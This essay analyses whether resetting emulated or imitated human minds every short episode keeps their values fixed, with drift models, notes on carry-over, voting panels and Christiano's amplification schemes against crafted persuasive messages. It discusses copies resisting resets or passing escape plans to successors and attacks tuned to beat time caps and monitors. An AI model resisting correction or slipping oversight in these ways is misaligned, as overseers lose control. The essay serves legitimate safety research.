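# Which Kinds of Value Change Brief Episodes Can and Cannot Prevent

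## Restarting a mind to keep its values fixed

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have proposed building it by copying people. Each copy would be software that behaves like one particular, trusted person. Its operators would run it for a short time, delete it and start again from a stored version, so that no copy runs long enough for its values to shift. People's values can change slowly, as when a generous official turns callous over twenty years, or quickly, as when a believer loses faith in one night. The proposal therefore depends on what can still change a trusted mind's values if it restarts every hour.

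A human imitation is any system that behaves as a particular human would. Engineers could try to make one by training a program on records of what a person wrote and did, until it predicts what that person would do next. They could also try to copy the brain itself, which would give them a whole brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation reproduces the inner workings that produced the behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to match the behaviour. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

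Operators could stop, store and restart either kind of copy like any other program. The saved state is the stored condition from which they start a copy. An episode is one run of a copy, from its start in the saved state until the operators delete or reset it. A reset ends one episode and begins the next from the same saved state, with no memory of the previous episode. A time cap is the maximum length of an episode, measured in subjective time, which is time as the running mind experiences it.

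A mind's subjective time can far exceed the time that passes outside it, and that is much of the reason for having a cap. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations that run up to a thousand times faster than people. At that speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks. At a hundred thousand times human speed, a thousand subjective years would take less than four days. Nobody has evidence of what a human character becomes after even three hundred years. With a cap of one subjective hour, the thousand years would be split into nearly nine million episodes, and no copy would ever be more than an hour older than the saved state.

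### Shulman's short-lived workers

Carl Shulman gave an early statement of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), and reached it partly through economics. Human productivity varies a great deal with fatigue, distraction and boredom. An employer could store an emulated worker at its most productive, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished, to free computing power for a fresh one. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of less than an hour or so. For a longer job, a copy would first learn the background, the operators would take a new snapshot, and copies of that snapshot would then do the job in pieces.

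The same routine would keep motives constant. Every copy starts with the loyalties of the saved state, so operators could test those loyalties at length before putting any copy to work. The copies' values would ordinarily diverge as their experiences differed, but copies that agreed to be deleted after a limited time would not run long enough for this to happen. Shulman wrote that the routine thereby prevents "ideological drift". He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related copies who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that economic and military competition would favour such groups.

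Shulman imagined billions of copies of one mind staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. Joint teams of copies from rival states could monitor a treaty, and regular resets would keep the monitors from carrying secrets home. Shulman also saw that the method preserves bad values as faithfully as good ones, so it could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

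All of this requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman thought that people who would accept it already exist. Someone who agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for a country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies carried on the soldier's life. But acceptance of deletion is itself a value, so it has to last until the end of the episode, like the copy's other values.

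Hanson's reply to the paper, *Shulman On Superorgs*, is mostly about the drawbacks of restarting a mind. Copies that adapt to different tasks acquire different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. An organisation that allows only brief copies of a single central mind could therefore innovate much less. Hanson also doubted that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it. This matters for Shulman's snapshots because operators who save a copy to keep a skill it has learned may also save any changes the learning made to its values. Anything from one episode that reaches later ones is carry-over, whether it is a new snapshot, a notebook or a finished piece of work.

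### Armstrong's toy model and the one-hour limit

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, reduced the idea to a toy model. A scientist who is both ethical and brilliant, a "Gandhi-Einstein", is uploaded, run at very high speed, and given the mission of taking over the world and turning it to good. Every subjective hour, the upload is reset to its initial condition. It can leave information for its next version, but only as a virtual book or library. Armstrong's scientist needs this carry-over because its single enormous project spans millions of episodes, whereas Shulman's typical worker finishes one small task and is gone. Written words would pass on less than memories, although reading a growing library would take up more and more of each hour.

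One reader of the proposal asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough to prevent a change of values. Another replied that certainty was unnecessary, since there is less opportunity for moral drift in an hour than in a thousand years. The first reader partly conceded, having initially taken the limit to be an hour of clock time, in which a fast copy could live through ages, rather than a subjective hour. One estimate, based on ordinary experience, was that values are unlikely to change much in an hour for people with stable, thoughtful personalities who live in stable environments and meet only moderate stimuli. Another reader would have extended the limit to a subjective week to give the copy time to write everything down. Others worried that even a Gandhi might come to resent the resets and pass on a plan for escape. Such a change of heart could happen in any hour, even if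 it was unlikely in each one.

Most people would probably accept the commenter's estimate, but its conditions exclude fast changes. Shocks and arguments do not easily change a stable personality. A stable environment has no deaths or explosions. Moderate stimuli exclude terror and the most persuasive thing anyone could show this particular person. That leaves almost nothing but gradual change, which is bound to be small over an hour.

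The conditions also fit the proposed work badly. A Gandhi-Einstein who sets out to take over the world will meet people who oppose the takeover. Shulman's copies serve as soldiers, police officers and treaty monitors, and people in such posts see violence at close range and deal with others who would gain by changing their loyalties. The comparison with a thousand years is right about changes that need a thousand years, or ten, but not about changes that take ten minutes. A thousand years of one-hour episodes contain as many hours as a thousand years of unbroken life, and a ten-minute change could begin in any of them.

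### What counts as a change of values

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that human values are malleable and distinguishes several ways they can change. A new value can replace an old one, as when someone who eats meat comes to think that animals matter morally and gives it up. A person can add a value, such as compassion, and keep all the others. A person can also refine a value. For example, someone who understood honesty as not saying false things may come to see misleading silences as dishonest too.

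Ammann counts a change in what someone cares about as a genuine value change if it makes a substantive difference to how the person reasons and behaves, and if it could have gone another way. If the outcome had been inevitable, one could say that a hidden value had merely unfolded. Forced behaviour does not qualify, because people who obey a gunman act against their values without changing them.

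A change of belief can look much like a change of values from the outside. In an example of Ammann's, a person who likes chocolates believes there are some in a yellow box, and so wants the box at hand. On learning that the box is empty, the person loses interest in it but still likes chocolates. Some philosophers would explain every apparent change of values this way, as new information about how to get a few fixed things such as pleasure. Ammann argues that a person's later values can't all have been there from the start, because the mind is limited. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people meet situations they had never considered and have no attitude towards, and they have to form one.

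This argument matters for resets because a copy doing unfamiliar work will also meet questions that the saved state never settled. It will settle them within the hour, but the reset will erase its answers, and the next copy will have to answer the questions again, possibly differently. Returning every copy to the same starting point therefore does not guarantee that all copies will take the same view of something new.

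A passing mood can change how someone acts without changing their values. An irritable person may be curt all afternoon, still judge curtness by the same standard as before, and often apologise in the evening. People usually tell a mood from a change in values by waiting to see if it passes, but a copy that runs for only an hour may not have time. While the mood lasts, the copy's decisions can be just as bad as if its values had changed.

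A person would also welcome some changes to their values. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's notion of aspiration, in which people work towards a value they can so far only half grasp, as someone might who wants to learn to love poetry. A copy might likewise notice a prejudice of its own and drop it. It is hard to say who should judge such a change, because people judge by the values they have ended up with and so tend to approve of them. A stricter test is whether the person in the saved state would agree to the change once the reasons were laid out. A reset undoes every change without any test, whether the copy has dropped a prejudice or become cruel. Operators who want to keep an improvement have to change the saved state, which risks keeping everything else the copy picked up.

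### Slow drift and fast change

Slow drift is a change of values that builds up from many small steps, none of them decisive. Fast change is one that a single event can complete within one episode. Either kind can be important, as the philosopher L. A. Paul's transformative experiences show. These experiences, which Ammann also discusses, alter a person fundamentally and in ways the person could not have foreseen. Examples include living in a wholly unfamiliar culture, which takes a while, and a brush with death, which can be over in a minute.

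One of Shulman's treaty monitors can illustrate the cases. Suppose the operators have copied an honest, patient weapons inspector who reports every violation and favours no government.

Without resets, the inspector might harden gradually. Factory managers lie year after year about what is behind the locked door. No single lie changes the inspector much, but after ten years the inspector treats every manager as a liar and no longer minds if an innocent one goes to prison.

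Grief or terror can also change values within an episode. Suppose the inspector is writing a report on a country and learns, twenty minutes into the episode, that a bomb from that country has killed their family. The inspector now wants the country to suffer and still has to finish the report.

Or the inspector reads just one argument, a scholar's sincere case that secret weapons on both sides keep the peace and that a conscientious inspector should leave some unreported. The inspector finds no flaw in it and stops reporting them.

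The last case is an attack, an input that someone has chosen to make the mind act against the values it started with. A government with something to hide has studied the inspector and writes a letter solely to get a clean report. The letter may contain an argument, a threat or a forged plea from an old friend.

| Case | Time it needs | Does anyone intend it? | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual hardening | Months or years | No | Perhaps, after a change of work |
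| Grief or terror | Minutes | Usually not | Often, over weeks or months |
| One argument | Minutes or hours | The author wants to persuade, and is sincere | If the reader later finds the flaw |
| Crafted message | As little as the attacker can manage | Yes | The attacker may need only one decision |

Whether a change would fade with time matters less here than in ordinary life. If a copy has forty minutes left, grief that would ease by spring will last the rest of its life. The reset then removes the grief, as it would a permanent change, but does not withdraw the report the inspector signed in the meantime.

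A time cap prevents a given value change only if it ends the episode before the minimum exposure, the least time or text that can produce that change. If hardening takes five hundred hours of lies, a one-hour cap easily prevents it. But if the letter takes four minutes to read, the cap would have to be shorter than four minutes, which would leave an inspector almost no time to inspect anything.

### Imitation as a route to safe AI in 2025 and 2026

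Nobody can yet run an emulation of a human brain. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on the field, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first will probably come in the next few decades, not the next few years. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but is now less sure that emulation would do so because AI is moving so fast. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* (2026) says a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons is still out of reach.

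The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that human-level general AI will almost certainly arrive before whole brain emulation. It also estimates that one emulation running at ordinary human speed would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 advanced AI chips, so the earliest copies would not run fast enough to live through centuries while their overseers slept.

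The memo describes another source of drift that Shulman and Armstrong did not discuss. Most current brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories. An emulation that worked for hours or days would need rules for how those connections change, which scientists understand poorly. If the rules were slightly wrong, the copy would probably remain coherent, but its emotions and personality would drift from the original's, much as a person's change with long-term drug use. Short episodes would limit this drift too, even though experience does not cause it.

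Learned imitation is much more readily available. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could wipe out humanity. They argue that a program that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of anybody, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. Training pushes the program towards good imitation. One of the six arguments supposes that a hidden agent inside the program imitates well during training and waits for a chance to act. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would add nothing to the accuracy of the imitation, so training would tend to gradually remove it.

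Even if they are right on every count, avoiding extinction is a much lower bar than keeping values constant. Their reasoning also implies that a human imitation may not stay as it started, because the better the imitation, the more closely it will follow what the real inspector would do when bereaved, persuaded or deceived.

Today's chatbots are looser imitations of people. They start as predictors of human text, and their makers then train them further to act as assistants. According to the 2026 post *Should we train LLMs to be human?*, Binz and colleagues found that year that this further training makes the models' responses less humanlike. How easily a chatbot changes course is therefore only partial evidence of how easily a copied person would.

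The resets may themselves change how the inspector behaves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, notes that a stored version nobody uses can affect a copy's behaviour only if the copy knows about it. The paper conjectures that a copy which knows that others can save, revert or duplicate it may become distinguishable from the original, especially to judges who watch for a long time and probe for caution and commitment. An inspector who knows that it will forget the hour might take a risk that the original, who would have had to live with the result, always refused. This could happen even if the inspector's values were exactly those of the saved state, and a shorter cap would not prevent it.

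## What a time limit does to slow drift and to random shocks

Suppose the treaty inspector has 1,000 subjective years of work ahead, and the operators must decide how long each episode should last. A simple model can show how much episode length matters, first for slow drift and then for sudden shocks. The model's figures are illustrative, so the pattern in the results matters more than any single number.

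### Drift as a random walk

A single number can represent how far the inspector's values have moved from those in the saved state. It starts every episode at zero, and each day's experience moves it slightly up or down with equal probability. If it rises above a certain level, the danger line, the inspector will do things that the person in the saved state would condemn.

Mathematicians call such a path a random walk. Many of the nudges cancel out, so the typical displacement grows only with the square root of time, and a mind typically takes four times as long to move twice as far. After 100 years in the model, the typical displacement (strictly, the standard deviation) equals the distance to the danger line.

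Let T be the length of an episode in years. By the end of the episode, the danger line is √(100/T) typical displacements from the starting point, which is two for a 25-year episode and ten for a one-year episode. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. The chance that the inspector finishes the episode beyond the line is therefore 1 − Φ(√(100/T)).

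That leaves out episodes in which the inspector crosses the line and then wanders back. A random walk that has just reached the line is as likely to finish below it as above it, so these episodes are exactly as common as the ones that finish beyond it. The chance p that a given episode crosses the line at some point is twice the first figure:

p = 2(1 − Φ(√(100/T)))

The task takes 1,000/T episodes, and each starts afresh. The chance that at least one of them crosses the line is 1 − (1 − p)^(1,000/T).

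| Length of episode | Number of episodes | Chance that a given episode crosses | Chance that at least one crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years (uncut) | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 years | 10 | 32% | 98% |
| 25 years | 40 | 4.6% | 85% |
| 10 years | 100 | 0.16% | 14.5% |
| 4 years | 250 | 0.00006% | 0.014% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | negligible | negligible |

When a drift takes a century, a 25-year cap makes a crossing more likely than having no cap. A four-year cap, about six times shorter, cuts the risk by a factor of about six thousand. A cap works against this kind of drift only when it is much shorter than the time the drift takes.

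Physics research on random searches explains why a long cap can backfire. *First Passage Under Restart* (Pal and Reuveni, 2016) considers a particle that moves at random until it hits a target. Occasionally returning the particle to its starting point can make it arrive sooner on average, because a reset brings it back when it has strayed far in the wrong direction. For the inspector, the target is the danger line, so straying far from it is safe. An inspector who has done so may need centuries to get back to the line, and a reset removes that distance.

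Pal and Reuveni also prove that no schedule of randomly timed resets reaches the target faster, on average, than the best fixed interval. A time cap is a fixed interval, so the worst possible schedule for the operators is a badly chosen cap. By their formula, with the model's numbers, the worst cap is about 90 years, which leads to a first crossing after 267 years on average. With a four-year cap, the average is about seven million years.

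A long cap is worse than no cap only if there is a single danger line. An inspector can become too lenient as well as too harsh. If a second line lay at the same distance on the other side, a run with no cap would almost certainly cross one of the two. A 25-year cap would lower that risk only to about 98%, while a four-year cap would still keep it to about 0.03%.

Armstrong's one-hour limit protects very well against random drift. Suppose the inspector drifted so fast that the typical displacement reached the danger line in 49 hours instead of 100 years. If there were only one such line, the chance that any of the nearly nine million one-hour episodes crossed it would still be only about 0.002%. Operators who use such short episodes can therefore badly misjudge the speed of a random drift without coming to harm.

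### Steady drift and drift that levels off

Some drift is steady and moves in one direction. For example, an inspector whom factory managers lie to every week will probably become more suspicious. If this drift alone reaches the danger line in 100 years, any cap below 100 years prevents the crossing, and any longer cap allows one in every episode. A short cap also limits steady drift more than it limits a random walk. In one year, the steady drift covers 1% of the distance to the line, while a random walk that typically covers the full distance in 100 years typically covers 10%.

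In the 1991 Gulf War, the computer in the Patriot missile defence system lost a little precision when it converted the time. *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, explains that the effect on the system's aim grew in direct proportion to its running time. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery that had run for over 100 hours looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud missile and failed to intercept it. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense*, Army officials had received Israeli data two weeks earlier indicating some loss of accuracy after eight hours. Since the error was proportional to running time, restarting the system every eight hours would have kept it below a twelfth of its size at Dhahran.

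Patriot crews usually switched the computers off briefly after several hours, according to an internal Army memo cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991). But the Army did not yet understand that long unbroken runs were harmful, so nobody treated the restart as a safeguard. The operators of a copied mind could make the same mistake if they allowed a longer episode whenever the work was urgent.

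Real drift probably combines a steady push with random nudges. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, show that for a diffusing particle, the effect of a cap depends on how strong the push is relative to the noise. If the inspector's random nudges stay as they were, very long caps delay the average crossing only when the push alone would reach the line in less than 50 years. With a weaker push, a very long cap makes the average crossing happen sooner, for the same reason as before. Short caps delay the average crossing whether the push is strong or weak.

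Drift can also level off. A new inspector might change quickly in the first years of the job and then settle. Suppose the inspector's final position is one and a half times as far away as the danger line, and the remaining gap to that position shrinks by 63% every five years. The inspector then crosses the line after about five and a half years. A five-year cap stops every copy just short of the line. Under a 25-year cap, every copy crosses the line and does 78% of its work beyond it, compared with more than 99% in a run with no cap. Operators gain little from a cap much longer than the settling time. If the final position lies short of the line, they don't need a cap against this drift.

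An inspector who has settled still has good and bad years. If random nudges continue while something pulls the inspector back towards the usual position, a crossing becomes about as likely in the fortieth year as in the thirtieth. From then on, age hardly affects the risk, and the drift behaves much like a series of random shocks.

### Shocks come at any age

The second half of the model covers sudden shocks, such as bereavement, terror or an overwhelming argument. Suppose these shocks occur once per 100 subjective years on average and are equally likely at every moment, however long the copy has been running. Each shock immediately pushes the inspector over the danger line, and the inspector stays there until the next reset.

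The inspector can expect about ten shocks over 1,000 years, however the operators divide the time. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−10), or about 99.995%, whether episodes are capped at a century, a year or a minute.

Eliazar and Reuveni give a rule that covers both drift and shocks. It uses the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, resets at any interval leave the average wait for the event unchanged. They also show that as episodes become very short, the average wait approaches one divided by the hazard rate at the start of a run. A random walk that starts some distance from the line has no chance of crossing it in the first instant, so its starting hazard is zero and short episodes can postpone the crossing almost indefinitely. The shocks have a starting hazard of 1/100 per year, so the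 average wait stays at 100 years.

Short episodes could even make shocks more frequent. Suppose a copy is disoriented for its first day, and a shock is ten times as likely then as on any later day. An inspector that runs continuously for 1,000 years has only one such day, but with one-hour episodes, every copy is still in its first day. Shocks would then occur about every ten years instead of every hundred.

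Maintenance engineers learned something similar about machines. According to WBDG, an online guide to building design and upkeep, Nowlan and Heap found that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, contrary to the long-held assumption that more frequent overhauls would prevent more failures. In their study and two later ones, from Sweden and the US Navy, random failures made up 77–92% of the total. Overhauls often increased the failures of complex equipment, which tends to fail more just after it returns to service. These percentages can't be applied to minds, but the idea that a younger copy must be safer is as natural as the engineers' assumption was, and could also be wrong.

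A time limit can still interrupt some shocks that take time to have an effect. If an argument takes ten minutes to read, about a sixth of the readings in one-hour episodes would start too late to finish, although the next copy might resume reading where the last one stopped.

What resets do reliably limit is how long a shock lasts. In an uncut run, the first shock comes after about 100 years on average and the inspector does the remaining work with altered values. In general, the share of work that comes after a shock in the same episode is:

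1 − (1 − e^(−T/100)) / (T/100)

By this calculation, about 90% of the work is bad in the uncut run, 11.5% with 25-year episodes and 0.5% with one-year episodes. In the one-year case, each of the ten shocks strikes at a random point in an episode and leaves half a year of bad work on average, for a total of about five years out of 1,000. With one-hour episodes, the ten shocks together spoil about five hours.

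Resets also limit how long drift lasts. In the model with one danger line, a 25-year cap raised the chance of a crossing from 75% to 85% but cut the share of work done after a crossing from 59% to about 1%, because an inspector who crosses the line late in an episode soon goes back to the start. Operators who care about the total amount of bad work would accept that cap, but those who can't tolerate a single crossing would not.

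If Shulman's armies of copies did a billion subjective years of work in one-year episodes, random drift would almost certainly never cause a crossing, but about ten million shocks would occur.

### Small mistakes and irreversible acts

For much ordinary work, five bad hours in a thousand years would be an excellent record. Suppose the inspector reads factory accounts and marks suspicious entries. Each batch is small, a second copy can check it, and a wrong mark leads to a wasted visit. The operators need a good average over many decisions, and a short time limit gives them one.

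They can improve on it by giving the same accounts to several copies. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could fix a society's values for millions of years, proposes a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds to remove drift that is effectively random. In the one-year model, each copy has a 0.5% chance of being in an altered state at a randomly chosen moment. If three copies judge independently, the chance that at least two are altered is less than 0.01%, compared with nearly 4% for 25-year episodes. The vote helps much less if the same news, such as the death of their shared family, upsets all three.

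Now suppose the inspector can publish the location of a country's missile submarines in a single message that nobody can take back. If one shocked copy in ten sends that message immediately, the chance that some copy does so during the 1,000 years is 63%, with or without the cap.

Many irreversible acts take longer than sending a message. An altered copy might need to wait for an opportunity that arises once in ten years. With one-year episodes, the altered copies have about five years in total to find one, so the expected number of disasters is about a half. With one-hour episodes, they have about five hours in total, and the chance of a disaster falls to roughly one in 17,500. An act that needs two hours of preparation is impossible within a one-hour episode, provided that a copy can't hand its preparations to the next.

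Operators can therefore help a good deal by adding a delay at the right point. If a fresh copy must approve a message before it is sent, that copy can check the shocked inspector's decision like any other output. But an inspector who has to decide within a minute whether an attack is under way can't wait for approval, so in that role short episodes offer little protection against a change that leads straight to the act.

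### What a reset leaves behind

So far, each copy in the model has started with nothing from its predecessors. Few jobs could work that way for 1,000 years. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that operators could easily reset a digital mind as often as they liked, but that constantly resetting all systems would prevent them from acting competently in the world. Some tasks need so little background that resets hardly matter, but an inspector in the middle of a long investigation needs to know what earlier copies found.

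Armstrong's toy model allows a book or library for this purpose. One commenter objected that the reset restores only the mind, while information can survive anywhere in the state of the world. Whether a copy accepts its next reset depends on its values, which the operators can make identical every time, and on what it finds when it wakes, which keeps changing. If one copy decided to resist, whatever it wrote or built would still be there for the next.

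Finished work carries the effects of one episode into later ones, so drift can build up in the inspector's surroundings even though no copy inherits another's memories. Suppose early copies of the inspector write harsh reports, a government responds with sanctions, and the country's factory managers become bitter. Later copies start with the original's patience but meet far more hostility than the original did, and they may all become harsh within the hour.

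A single event can also cause more than one shock. If the inspector's family dies, a mind that runs continuously learns of it once and grieves, but each new copy starts from a state saved before the deaths, so it may ask about the family and hear the news for the first time. The operators can withhold the news or lie, but an inspector who discovers the lie has a new reason to distrust them. In a week of one-hour episodes, one death outside could cause more shocks than the model's expected number for 1,000 years.

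Notes can rebuild drift more gradually. Let c be the share of a copy's drift that its notes pass on to the next copy, and let each episode of length T add the same small amount of steady drift. The second copy inherits c times the first copy's drift, the third inherits c times the second's total, and so on. If c is below one, the total drift over many episodes approaches 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) times the drift from one episode. A single mind would drift that far in an unbroken run of length T/(1 − c).

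With one-year episodes and notes that pass on half the drift, the limit is two years' worth of drift. If the notes pass on 90%, the limit is ten years' worth, and at 99% it is 100 years' worth, which brings the inspector to the danger line. With one-hour episodes, the limit at 99% is only 100 hours' worth, far below that line. But a copy that lives for an hour depends on its notes for almost everything it knows about the job, so the notes are likely to pass on a larger share of the drift.

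The share could also exceed one. For example, an inspector writes a slightly suspicious note, and the next copy, who cannot remember how thin the evidence was, treats it as established fact and writes a stronger one. If each handover increases the accumulated drift by 1%, one-hour copies reach the danger line after about 912 episodes, or 38 days of subjective time. One-year copies take about 70 years at the same rate per handover. Frequent resets are worse here because they require more handovers.

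Notes can prolong shocks too. Suppose bereavement makes one copy vengeful, and each vengeful copy's notes have a 90% chance of making the next copy equally vengeful. With one-year episodes, the share of work done in an altered state then rises from 0.5% to about 9%, which removes most of the benefit that the cap gave over 25-year episodes.

Passing on fewer notes makes each reset more complete, but the operators lose useful work. At 250 words a minute, the inspector can read 15,000 words in a one-hour episode. If each copy adds 500 words that its successors must read, the thirty-first copy has no time left to inspect anything. Someone has to shorten the notes, and whoever does so decides which suspicions and doubts to keep. A longer episode would leave more time for reading, but also for the changes that the time limit was meant to prevent.

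*AGI and Lock-in* notes that even the necessary facts can change a judgement, particularly when there are many ways to summarise a complex situation. It suggests starting several fresh copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. If their verdicts depend on the order, the operators have some warning that the way the evidence is summarised is affecting the judgement. This test fails if every summary contains the same false accusation, because the copies will then agree on a wrong conclusion.

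### Updating the saved state

Notes pass on only what a copy manages to put into words, but a new saved state also keeps changes the copy never noticed. This is a drawback of the snapshots Shulman proposed for longer jobs, and it isn't apparent from the time cap alone.

In the random-walk model, how far values typically drift depends on the total experience that has gone into the current saved state. If operators run one-year episodes but always start the next copy from the end of the last one, drift carries over from each copy to the next, and the chance of a crossing returns to 75%. If they instead save one copy's year of learning every century, the saved state accumulates ten years of drift over the whole task, and its typical displacement is about a third of the distance to the danger line. If they do so every decade, it accumulates 100 years of drift, and the typical displacement reaches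 the line.

Operators' choice of which copy to save may also push the drift in one direction. Shulman imagined training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and building the next generation from the best performers. Suppose ruthless inspectors score slightly better than scrupulous ones, with a correlation of only 0.1 between ruthlessness and test scores. The best of 1,000 copies would typically score a little over three standard deviations above the average, so choosing the top scorer every year would still carry the saved state over the danger line in about 31 years. Shulman also worried that competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk to values.

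Tests of loyalty could catch this drift if they compared each new state with the original. In one year of random drift, the inspector typically moves a tenth of the way to the danger line, so an examiner who compares each snapshot only with the one before might pass every step until the total was disastrous. An examiner who has the original state can see the total change, and can also start up the original and show it what the newer version wants to do.

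*AGI and Lock-in* recommends having less experienced versions of a system check more experienced ones. For research work, it proposes finding the smallest changes that would give a trusted system a needed skill, testing the result, and having copies that spend much less time on the subject approve each new design. The supervisors may not follow every step, but they could still stop a catastrophic one. Short episodes also make testing easier, because testers need to cover only the inputs a copy could receive before its next reset.

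The examiners need some of the same information as the copy they examine, so whatever changed the copy may change them too. According to the essay, a few unaffected examiners would be enough to alert the operators, who could then reset everyone involved. In the case of the inspector with the persuasive letter, at least one examiner would have to read enough of it to judge it and remain unconvinced.

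## Deliberate attacks and persuasive arguments that fit inside one episode

A random shock usually changes only one copy, so the others can outvote it, but a letter designed to change the inspector's mind may work on every copy that reads it. Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want, described this difference in essays beginning in 2016, using imaginary copies of himself as the example.

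Suppose that on one day in a million, a copy of Paul feels an irresistible urge to cause mass destruction. A team of copies can fail much less often, and Christiano calls building such a team reliability amplification. In one version, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. If the copies fail independently, two of the three will feel the urge on the same day about once in 330 billion days. That is the best case, because honest copies may not agree, and a bad copy may propose something whose harm they overlook. The target in Christiano's example is only one failure in a billion days.

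Suppose a clever argument convinces a copy of Paul to sabotage the team. If ten copies read it, all ten will be convinced, so a vote among them will not prevent the sabotage. Making a team harder to attack than any of its members is a separate task, which Christiano calls security amplification.

Voting protects against an adversary only while most of the voters are sound. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on combining several AI models, describes a method whose safety guarantee holds as long as the adversary controls less than half of them. If the voters are all copies from one saved state, an adversary who can turn one can probably turn them all. Operators could instead build the panel from copies of different people. If a given letter had a 1% chance of turning any one person, independently of the rest, it would turn at least two of three different people about 0.03%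 of the time, compared with near 1% for three copies of the same person. The real gain would be smaller, since an argument that persuades one thoughtful inspector is more likely than most to persuade another.

### When a time cap blocks an attack

An inspector can't read 20,000 words in an hour, so a one-hour cap blocks an attack that needs at least that many, but it doesn't block one that needs 500 words, which the inspector can read in two minutes.

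Exposure to an argument includes time spent thinking about it as well as reading it. An argument that takes a minute to read might persuade only after a night of thought, and a one-hour cap on episodes would block it. But carry-over can undo this protection if one copy records that the first ten steps of an argument are sound and the next copy starts at step eleven.

Nobody tries to speed up slow drift, but an attacker who knows about the cap will look for something that works within it. The operators therefore need to know the shortest exposure to any possible message that could turn the inspector, and they can learn little about that from the typical exposure. Experiments can measure how far one sitting of persuasion moves people's opinions, but they can't rule out that a shorter, untried message would work.

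Even capping episodes at one minute would leave the attacker 250 words, and it would make the inspector useless. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 250-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many for the operators to check. Christiano's approach limits what each copy reads instead of how long it runs.

### Dividing a message into simpler questions

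The approach belongs to a larger plan called iterated amplification. Engineers start with a program that imitates a trusted person and have many copies of it work as a team, which can answer harder questions than one copy can. They train a new program to imitate the team using less computation, build a team from copies of the new program, and repeat. A good imitation shares the person's weaknesses, which could then pass from program to program. Christiano hoped that each round could remove some of these weaknesses by having the team divide every difficult question into simpler ones.

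Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and k₀ the complexity of the basic questions, which the team cannot divide any further. The plan requires kₐ to be greater than k₀. If it is, the team can keep dividing any dangerous message until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, so no copy ever reads an attack. An attack on the whole team must then be more complex than an attack on one member, and the next round can raise the required complexity again. If kₐ is less than k₀, some question that a copy has to read whole may itself be an attack.

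Christiano measures complexity by how hard it would be to come up with a question by chance. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by all sorts of harmless methods, and let µ(Q) be the probability that this person picks question Q. The complexity of Q is then:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the average number of picks needed to get it. Because complexity depends on how often a question comes up, a long customs form that thousands of people fill in every day can be simpler than a short, very peculiar sentence.

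The pieces of a question can be simpler than the whole because many different questions share them. "When did this happen?" comes up when someone asks if an event helped cause the Great Depression, and also when someone asks if it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano supposes that half the time, the random picker chooses a larger question and then takes one of the N smaller questions that arise in answering it. If the larger questions that lead to Q′ are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the probability of picking Q′ is more than:

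(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Suppose each large question divides into 16 smaller ones, and 1,000 equally likely large questions lead to the same small one. The small question is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any of the large ones, which makes it about five bits simpler. If only a few large questions led to it, the formula would not guarantee any simplification. A piece has to be general enough that a reader can't guess where it came from. "Is the date on this invoice later than the date on that one?" is easily general enough, but a fragment that could only have come from one particular letter is not.

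Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. The reasoning can still hold under a different definition, as long as dividing questions makes them simpler and the simplest ones are safe.

### How many questions are safe

Nobody has measured kₐ for any person, but Christiano made a rough estimate for a thoughtful AI researcher briefed on every known danger. One person writing a new question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano guessed that if they tried at all to find attacks, they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random. At 100 times as often, a year's work by ten people is as good a test as 200 million random questions.

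A test of 10⁸ random questions is therefore feasible, and Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that this many would contain no attack. Christiano felt pretty unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and had no firm view about where in between attacks would start to appear. These are one researcher's intuitions. Even working 1,000 times more efficiently than random picking, the same ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions.

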